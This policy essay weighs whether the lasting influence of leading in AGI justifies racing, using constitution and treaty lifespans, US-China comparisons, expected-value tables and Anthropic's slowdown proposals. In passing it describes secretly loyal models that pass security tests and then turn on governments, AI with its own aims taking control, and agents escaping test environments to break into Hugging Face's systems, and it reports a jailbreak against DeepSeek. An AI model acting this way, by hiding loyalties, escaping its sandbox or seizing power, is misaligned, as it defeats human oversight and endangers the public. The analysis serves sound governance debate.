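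National constitutions are meant to last, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half survive more than 19 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years since 1789. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, Jones (2025) calculates an average of 43 years in Western Europe and North America and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. These averages count constitutions still in force at their current age, so the final figures will be higher. The Dominican Republic's 23 constitutions before the end of the Second World War lasted just over four years on average.

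The constitutions that survive longest may do so by changing. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years by 2014, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Ginsburg and Melton attributed the survival of Norway's constitution largely to how easy it is to amend. The original text of 1814 barred Jews from the country, but parliament removed that clause in 1851, so the constitution outlasted one of its founders' values.

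Treaties are fairly durable once countries join them. Between 1945 and 2010, countries ratified multilateral treaties more than 74,000 times and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times. Intergovernmental organisations are less durable, and more than a third of those created since 1815 no longer exist. Nyarko found in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* that American treaties, which need the Senate's consent, last longer than agreements that presidents make without it. He thinks this is because getting consent takes more political capital and so signals a stronger commitment.

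Even treaties without an end date usually let countries leave. *Article XV* of a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets any country withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in danger.

The last column below makes these lifetimes comparable by showing the yearly risk of ending that would give something a 50% chance of lasting that long.

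| Arrangement | Lifetime | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model version (GPT-4 in ChatGPT) | 2 years | 29% |
| National constitution (Elkins and colleagues) | 19 years for the typical one | 3.6% |
| Technical standard (TCP/IP) | Almost 44 years so far | 1.6% |
| Treaty regime (nuclear non-proliferation) | 56 years so far | 1.2% |
| US constitution | 237 years so far | 0.3% |
| AI-enforced institution | 1 million years in theory; none exists | 0.00007% |

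To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an AI-enforced institution would need an annual risk of ending about 50,000 times lower than a typical constitution's. Finnveden and colleagues would say that past institutions lacked the methods they propose, so their lifetimes are weak evidence about what AGI could do. That reply is fair for an institution without rivals. But if two nuclear powers had a 0.1 percent chance each year of a war that ended both their systems, the systems' chance of survival would fall to half in about 690 years. An arrangement that lasted that long could still matter enormously, but it would not be permanent.

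### What could last without dominance

The spread of a country's political values abroad, which advocates of racing emphasise most, is the part of the prize least likely to last. Companies replace their models every few years, and each time the developer, its government or its customers can change the model's values. An American company that stayed ahead for decades might have influence for that long, but only if it kept winning customers and choosing the same values. A lead of a year or two would not by itself secure such lasting influence.

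Technical formats and treaties that suit both rivals could last for decades, even after the leader lost its technical lead, but they would reflect little of its politics.

A country's domestic system could last longest, especially if AGI meant its government no longer depended on human soldiers and officials. Nuclear deterrence would then protect the loser's system as well as the winner's. The United States could use a lead to make its own institutions more secure, but it could also do that without being first, as long as its nuclear weapons still prevented conquest.

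The winner of the race could install an AI-enforced government in a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, and perhaps keep it in place for generations. If no other great power intervened, the winner might have the dominance that Finnveden and colleagues require for lock-in, but only within that country. Value lock-in could therefore happen in parts of the world even if nobody could impose it everywhere.

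Space might be another exception. MacAskill argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that launching small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. The first country with an AGI-driven industrial boom might therefore claim vast resources without invading anyone. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but a country far enough ahead might ignore it. Its rivals would have a strong reason to threaten war before the spacecraft left, and the leader might prefer to negotiate a division of the star systems.

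## Whose values a winner would lock in

The values a winner locked in would depend on who controlled the AI, though advocates of racing usually assume they would be the winning country's. An AI system gets its instructions from particular people, who may not want what their constitution or party programme promises. If the United States reached AGI first, the people in control could be the voters, the president, a company's executives, or a small group that had escaped supervision. None of them would be in control if the AI had aims of its own.

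### Voters, governments and companies

Voters control AI only indirectly, by choosing the people who regulate or command it, and the next election can replace those people with others who have a different idea of American values. President Biden's government told federal agencies to check whether the AI they used treated racial or other groups unfairly. In his 2025 order on federal AI, President Trump instead described diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out of models.

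This is normal politics as long as the next government can reverse the policy. With lock-in, a country's permanent values could depend on who happened to win the last election before AGI. Trump won in 2024 with just under half of the popular vote.

China's professed values are no more settled. Under Mao, the Communist Party abolished most private business, and under Deng Xiaoping it brought markets back. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, and Xi had the limit removed in 2018. A Chinese victory might therefore lock in one man's views.

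In the United States, private companies control the leading models and write most of the models' rules. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) lists AI companies among the threats to freedom, though he admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. These companies have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build military hardware in private and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without answering to anyone.

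In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for companies to build AGI and that people would refuse if asked. Congress could stop the companies and hasn't, which is a weak form of consent.

### How a small group could seize power

A president who wants to arrest the opposition needs police officers to make the arrests, and they can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

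In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Once AI can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader can use systems that obey only the leader in place of people who might refuse orders. A very small group, or even one person, could then take over a country without winning anyone else's support.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only 20 people, the chance is 82 percent. Real plotters choose people they trust and can survive some refusals, so the true difference is probably smaller, but it would still be large.

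Instead of replacing staff openly, the head of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal. Military robots with such loyalty might pass every security test, then turn on the government after the army had bought them. Models that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on. Alternatively, a few insiders could keep the best system to themselves and use its skill at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

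Insiders may already have a version of this exclusive access. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked whether some of their companies' internal models can safely be released at all. Keeping a dangerous model private protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also leaves a few people with abilities nobody else has.

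The argument applies to democracies because elections and court rulings take effect only if the people with guns respect them. Established democracies have had few coups, partly because so many people would have to join one. An elected leader might not need a sudden coup and could instead replace civil servants and soldiers with AI over several years in the name of efficiency. Each step might be legal.

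The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, rulers will still need staff who can obstruct them. But a would-be dictator might need to replace only the people who use force and the people who watch for plots.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to build models that refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and to let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Racing makes some of this harder. Each additional body with access is another place a rival could steal the model from, so a government trying to protect a lead has a reason to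 limit access.

### Amodei's warning to democracies

Amodei ranks the threats by severity. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI, autocracy and high-tech surveillance. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, ahead of AI companies and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He reasons that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop an army or intelligence service from turning on its own citizens. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

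He worries most about four tools: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda, and AI advice on strategy. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home outright.

Existing law might not be enough to prevent mass surveillance. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation on public street corners without breaking the constitution. In the past nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate the loyalty of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice because democracies may need them for defence. His main fear there is that too few people will have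 their "fingers on the button", and he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

These limits would have to restrain a very powerful state, because Amodei also wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, and points out that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment for a nuclear response. He also thinks a balance of power would leave each autocracy free to repress its own people.

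Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a stake in this argument because it sells AI to the American government. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions a defence contract worth up to 200 million dollars and Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, whose software the American immigration authorities use to find migrants. The article concludes that Amodei's products could help strengthen autocracy in the United States.

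A month after the essay, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A government refused by one company can usually find another supplier. Elected officials could also reasonably ask why a private company should decide what the army may do. Limits written into law would avoid both problems, but only as long as the government obeyed them.

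### When the AI itself is in charge

If an AI system that doesn't share its makers' aims takes control, the makers' nationality hardly matters. A human coup could make such a takeover more likely. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. A system with other aims could then keep the power for itself.

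People might also hand over power on purpose. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that the same could apply to other decisions.

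Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei spoke of wanting to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and in 2024 he described a possible future economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources among people. But he also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. According to Castro, he compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also said that AI may need limits on how independently it builds its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will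 to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's rivals take nearly the same position in public. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposes a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accuses other executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans. All these companies sell AI that does more and more work on its own, and some of their leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they expect to happen.

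Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to sideline humans. He calls this a "silent consensus", and The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they consider the outcome inevitable, not because they consider it good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a researcher at a large AI company who held this view. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's own writing can fairly be read as supporting a handover to AI.

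The distinction between governing and completing tasks is much clearer for a car than for a tax authority in which AI drafts the rules, decides the cases and hears the appeals. Each of these is a task, but together they are a large part of government. What matters is whether people could still overrule the AI and run the office without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any company has a plan to keep both possible. He considers every alternative to a handover that he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

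So the citizens of the winning country might not govern it for long, and some of the people building the technology already expect this.

### Comparing an American victory with a Chinese one

The best argument for preferring an American victory is that the United States has ways of correcting its government. In 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise this, and Congress ended the programme a few weeks later. In China the press, the courts and the legislature all answer to the Communist Party, and voters cannot remove it for its treatment of the Uyghurs. In its 2025 report on political rights and civil liberties, Freedom House, an American organisation long funded mainly by the US government, gave the United States 84 points out of 100 and China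 9.

People who doubt that the difference would last can cite the same two examples. The phone programme ran for years before the public could object to it, and the American score has fallen since 2010, when it was 94. If AGI arrives during a period of democratic decline, the safeguards that make an American victory attractive could be weaker when they are needed most.

Racing could further weaken democratic checks, because governments keep their most valuable military projects secret. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months in 1945 but learned of the atomic bomb only after he became president. Most members of Congress had funded the project without knowing what it was. Voters, judges and journalists can't correct a decision they don't know about, so the United States' advantages over China would matter least in a secret AGI project.

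An American-led order could be democratic at home and still feel like foreign rule in Brazil or Kenya. Britain similarly gave more of its own people the vote in the nineteenth century while ruling India without Indians' consent. About 96 percent of people live outside the United States and can't vote in its elections. The 2015 reform mainly protected Americans, and the agency still collects foreigners' messages without individual warrants.

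A Chinese-led order would have the same fault and fewer critics at home. Beijing promises to respect every country's sovereignty, which appeals to governments that dislike American lectures. But the promise protects governments more than the people they govern.

More than 90 percent of Chinese citizens express support for the Party when researchers ask directly. When Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used a method that hid each person's answer, support fell to between 50 and 70 percent. That is still a large share, but the drop suggests that many people are afraid to say what they think. It is therefore hard to know what values the Chinese public would choose if it controlled the AI.

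Overall, the American system still looks clearly better at removing bad rulers and admitting mistakes. This makes an American victory preferable if that system survives the arrival of AGI and keeps control of it. If it doesn't, the comparison is between two small groups of powerful people, and it is much less obvious which would be worse.

### Why today's values should not be permanent

Even a country with excellent institutions could be wrong to lock in its values. In almost every past society, respectable people accepted something that later generations found appalling, such as slavery or the exclusion of women from politics. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that people today are probably doing something comparable without realising it. They could be wrong about many subjects, including the treatment of animals, prisoners,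 the distant poor and future generations. If a society had a 90 percent chance of being right on each of ten independent questions, it would have only a 35 percent chance of being right on all of them.

AGI would also raise questions that nobody has had to settle, such as whether digital minds can suffer and whether they should vote. Existing values give little guidance on these.

One reply is that moral change isn't always progress. Germany was more democratic in 1928 than in 1938, and a democrat there in 1928 would have been right to want some values locked in. But that democrat most needed to protect free elections and a free press, which let people correct their mistakes. Making even these permanent means treating a few present values as more certain than the rest.

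MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes as long as it needs to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Robin Hanson objects that only a powerful world government could hold everyone back for that long. Such a government might never give up its power, so trying to avoid lock-in could cause it. People might also reflect for centuries and still disagree.

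A less ambitious approach is to put expiry dates on important decisions. For example, a treaty on claims in space could lapse after 20 years unless its members renewed it. This wouldn't stop a country strong enough to ignore the treaty, but it would keep a temporary majority from binding everyone by default.

### Sharing power

Sharing power would reduce the harm if one party's values turned out to be bad. The winner might also lose little by sharing. If AGI made the world a thousand times richer, a country with half of that wealth could still give its citizens almost everything they wanted. A guaranteed half would then be much better for them than a 50 percent chance of everything. This reasoning fails for anyone who wants as much of something as possible, or who can't tolerate other people living differently.

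Forethought has suggested Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for building AGI jointly. The United States had the best technology and began with about 61 percent of the votes. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 percent, so the United States gave up control, and the organisation kept working. But the Soviet Union stayed out and started a rival system, so Intelsat is better evidence that the United States could share power with its friends than that it could share power with China.

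Sharing within a country may be easier to achieve. Congress could bar any official from commanding military AI alone, and require that courts and the opposition have their own access to the best systems. These measures don't depend on trusting Beijing, and they would make it harder for anyone to seize control of the winning country's AI and replace the country's values with their own.

### What determines the size of the gap

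The difference in value between an American and a Chinese victory depends on how good each possible holder of power would be and how likely each is to end up in charge. Suppose someone values a world led by a lasting democracy at 100 points, one led by an American or Chinese dictatorship at 30, and one controlled by AI with other aims at 0. The table adds one complication at a time, using illustrative probabilities.

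| Assumption | American victory | Chinese victory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country keeps its present system | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| AI has a 20% chance of taking control in either case | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| The United States also has a 20% chance of becoming a dictatorship | 66 | 24 | 42 |
| China also has a 10% chance of becoming a democracy | 66 | 31 | 35 |

The gap has halved, but the American victory is still much better. Someone who thinks an AI-enabled dictatorship is as terrible as Amodei does might value it at 0 instead of 30, which would widen the final gap to 50. Someone who expects both countries to treat outsiders badly, even as democracies, might value a world led by either one as a lasting democracy at 60 instead of 100, which would narrow the final gap to 15.

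The table's figures also hold only if the winner decides what happens everywhere. If nuclear deterrence preserves the loser's system and most other countries keep their own, the winner decides much less. If the winner had influence over a tenth of what matters, the 35-point gap would shrink to 3.5 points.

Policy partly determines these probabilities. If legal limits on military AI made an American dictatorship 10 percentage points less likely and a lasting democracy 10 points more likely, they would add 7 points to the value of an American victory. They would also protect Americans if China reached AGI first.

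## When the prize would justify racing

A lead in AI may bring a country some lasting influence over the world's rules, but racing for the lead adds danger. A simple test compares the two. Racing pays only if

q × s × d × B > r × C

The left side is the expected gain. *q* is how much racing raises a country's chance of leading, *s* is the share of the world's rules that a leader can shape, and *d* is the fraction of this influence that lasts. *B* is how much better the world would be under this country's values than under its rival's. On the right side, *r* is how much racing raises the chance of catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, and *C* is how bad that catastrophe would be.

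Suppose a catastrophe would destroy everything of value, so C is 100. Let B be 30, slightly below the 35-point gap in the earlier comparison of an American and a Chinese victory. Let q be 0.3, so racing raises the chance of leading from, say, 50 to 80 percent. If the leader got full and permanent control, s and d would both be 1, the left side would be 9, and racing would be worth up to 9 percentage points of added risk. If the leader could shape only a fifth of the rules (s = 0.2) and 30 percent of that influence lasted (d = 0.3), the left side would be 0.54, and racing would be worth up to about half a point of added risk.

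These illustrative numbers give a sense of scale, but nobody has measured any of them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe without a race at 5 percent should oppose racing in the second case if it would raise that chance to 6 percent. Racing would also make smaller disasters, such as a huge cyberattack, more likely, and a full calculation would add their harm to the right side.

### Which inputs matter most

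Doubling any input on the left side doubles the acceptable risk, so the most important inputs are the ones people know least about. The table starts from the second case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Acceptable added risk | High value | Acceptable added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of leading (q) | 0.05 | 0.09 points | 0.6 | 1.1 points |
| Share of rules shaped (s) | 0.05 | 0.14 points | 0.8 | 2.2 points |
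| Fraction that lasts (d) | 0.02 | 0.04 points | 1 | 1.8 points |
| Value gap (B) | 15 | 0.27 points | 50 | 0.9 points |

The range for B comes from the earlier comparison of the two victories, and the other ranges are guesses. How much a leader can shape, and for how long, makes a bigger difference than B. People who favour racing focus mostly on B, describing how bad a Chinese-led world would be, but in this example even a gap of 50 justifies less than one point of added risk.

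People can easily overestimate q, because it is only the amount by which racing raises the chance of leading. American companies have led AI development since 2023. If the United States had an 80 percent chance of leading without racing, q could be at most 0.2.

The inputs s and d also tend to rise together, since a country that could dictate everyone's rules could probably keep them in place. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of full and permanent control, and that the weaker case applies otherwise. The acceptable risk then rises from 0.54 to 0.96 points, and almost half of that total comes from the 5 percent chance. So someone who argues for racing by citing exports and standards may be relying on a small chance of world domination, and would need to explain why nuclear weapons would not prevent it.

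The answer also depends on who does the calculation. A Brazilian or Kenyan who expects either winner to treat outsiders badly might set B at 15, which halves the acceptable risk, although a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone. A Chinese official who prefers Chinese values can use the same test to justify a Chinese race. If both countries race, their efforts largely cancel out, so neither becomes much more likely to lead, but the danger rises for everyone.

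### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) develops this last point into a full argument that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Its first part grants what supporters of racing believe: AGI may come soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the rival may race too, and a rival with such an advantage would be a grave threat.

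AGI could lead to catastrophe in at least five ways. An AI with its own aims could take over. People could misuse an AI that obeys them. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Rapid disruptions could pile up until societies collapse. Or people could gradually hand over power to AI because anyone who refused would fall behind. Making AI reliably do what its makers intend would by itself remove only the first danger. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time. Racing shortens that time and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

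Racing could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which the political case for racing assumes will hold. A government that feared that AI could find and destroy its arsenal might launch on weaker evidence of an attack. In a race, the two sides would have less time to agree on precautions.

The philosophers also doubt that safety research can keep up. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of models stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it, or use it for safety work, before a more dangerous one replaces it. Many safety researchers work on tests that show when a model has become too dangerous, but those tests are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

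Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in four payoff tables. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and a higher number means a better result. The table below combines the four and shows one country's payoffs.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
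| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. A race is worse once the dangers are counted, but each country still has the same incentive to race.

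The third row reflects doubts about the prize itself. A decisive advantage may require AI many steps ahead of the rival's, and the rival can stop the leader from getting that far ahead. It could steal the model or sabotage the leader's data centres. AI companies reach only about the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would keep out the best-equipped governments. A sudden burst of AI self-improvement might produce a big enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system.

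Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the third row that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is true only in a narrow sense, because racing still gives the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore still race. Their case depends heavily on the last row, where cooperation raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. If the numbers are taken literally, a country should hold back when it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The philosophers warn against taking them literally, because they chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

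They also argue that a country's choice changes its rival's. If the United States races, Chinese leaders are more likely to think they must race to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is hopeless. This can make holding back the better choice even in the second row. Suppose China has a 60 percent chance of holding back if the United States does, but only a 20 percent chance if the United States races. Holding back would then be worth 1.8 on average (0.6 × 3), and racing 1.6 (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1).

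In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no AGI race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. They feared that talk of an inevitable race would cause one. Some of these signs have weakened since, but a government can still make a race more or less intense.

### What nuclear deterrence changes

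Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call a contest for the political prize an AGI race. They think a race needs a clear finish, which only a decisive advantage provides. They point out that there is no "GDP race", even though countries want to grow faster than their rivals. Losing would also be much less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage, because it could not dominate all the other countries combined and they might catch up.

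Companies can cut corners to win customers or to please a government that wants to set the rules, and the added danger is the same whether or not there is a finish line. But the point about losing is important, because all four rows give a country that holds back alone 0, the worst result, on the assumption that its rival goes on to dominate it. If its nuclear weapons prevent that, its payoff should be higher. It might even be better than the payoff when both race, because only one country would be rushing. Changing the 0 in the third row to 1.5 would make holding back at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did.

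If nobody can win by force, the political case for racing is weaker, because the prize is smaller and losing the race is less dangerous.

### A less careful rival

Racing might make a catastrophe less likely if the rival would otherwise lead and would be more reckless. Anthropic offers some evidence for this, reporting that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025 and that none had disclosed testing whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

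That evidence is mostly about people misusing AI. American companies look less careful about keeping control of their own systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's computers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several other targets, including a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and notes that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents.

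Suppose, though, that the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the rival leads and 10 percent if one's own country leads. Raising the chance of leading by 30 points would cut the overall risk by 1.5 points. A country could then accept about 2 points of added risk from hurrying, 1.5 of them justified by safety and only 0.5 by the political prize. If the rival is more reckless, its recklessness is a much better reason to want a lead than the chance to spread one's values.

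But a country that reaches AGI first doesn't stop its rival from building the same dangerous system some months later. Most of the 1.5 points would disappear unless the leader used those months to build defences or persuade the rival to be more careful.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic's other safety argument is that a lead of 12 to 24 months would let companies test their models properly. This works only if the leader slows down and uses some of its lead for testing, since continuing at full speed would extend the lead without giving it more time to test.

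In September 2026, four months after Anthropic published its argument, the company's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the research that produces better AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

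Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to slow down made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thinks they can learn much from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

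Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the essay's passage on China and explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead. A lead would therefore give them time, as Anthropic's earlier paper suggested, but that time looks too short. In the sequel to his essay, Amodei wrote that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Using the whole lead would usually give democracies a year at most, which is the minimum Amodei wants, and would leave nothing in reserve.

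According to the same passage, American companies are only a few months apart, so a company that slowed down alone would be overtaken by an American competitor before a Chinese one. A national lead gives companies time only if they slow down together or their government makes them. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination face legal obstacles and would need the government's help.

### The six-week delay

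Anthropic did use some of its lead. Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from raw data.) He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones.

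This is evidence that a leading company will give up some speed for safety, but the time gained may be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and most progress doesn't depend on the new model.

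The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland's group estimates that a continued wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The group expects such a law to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months.

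Lifland doubts that a lead of any realistic length would be enough. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress, and the United States' lead over China is far shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume their research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

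Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the sequel. A week later, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei and Lifland both want China in the agreement, but they disagree about whether the United States should stop first.

Another disagreement is about how a leading company affects the rest of the field. Amodei thinks it can get competitors to adopt safer practices, for example because job candidates come to expect them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's competitors copy its racing as well as its safety practices. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also set a good example from second place.

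### Whether slowing down is a gift to China

Elliot Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) made the opposite complaint soon after the September essay. It sided with President Trump, who had been posting about the importance of winning. How much a slowdown would help China depends on how much of the American lead it uses up. If Anthropic's delay set back American AI by six weeks, it would use between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right about the two or three days, it would use about 1 percent. A delay that short would help China very little, but it would also add very little safety.

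A serious slowdown would sacrifice more, though perhaps less than Leavy fears. Parrack, writing for Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. With equally good models, that might let the American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast. By these estimates, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety work and customers.

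The United States would also keep a large advantage in using AI. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces. Parrack also doubts that rushing saves much time, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. All this suggests that racing improves the American chance of leading less than people assume. The argument depends on export controls that keep most advanced chips out of China, and Parrack considers what would happen if they failed.

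A very large lead could create its own dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became lasting. He also asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. A country could have the best model while its rival had more robots and factories. The safety argument depends on a lead in the most dangerous models, because developers need time to test them, but influence over foreign customers may depend more on price and supply.

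Some critics distrust Amodei, who proposed the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Limiting every company's speed could help the leader stay in front, but it would also cost the leader money, and outside evaluators could catch it breaking its promises. Karpf's objection is a good reason for a government to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

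### Other ways to gain influence

The case for racing should count only the influence that a country couldn't gain more safely. Suppose exports, chip controls and work on standards could provide three quarters of the influence in the weaker case above. Racing would then add only the last quarter, and the acceptable risk would fall from 0.54 to about 0.14 points.

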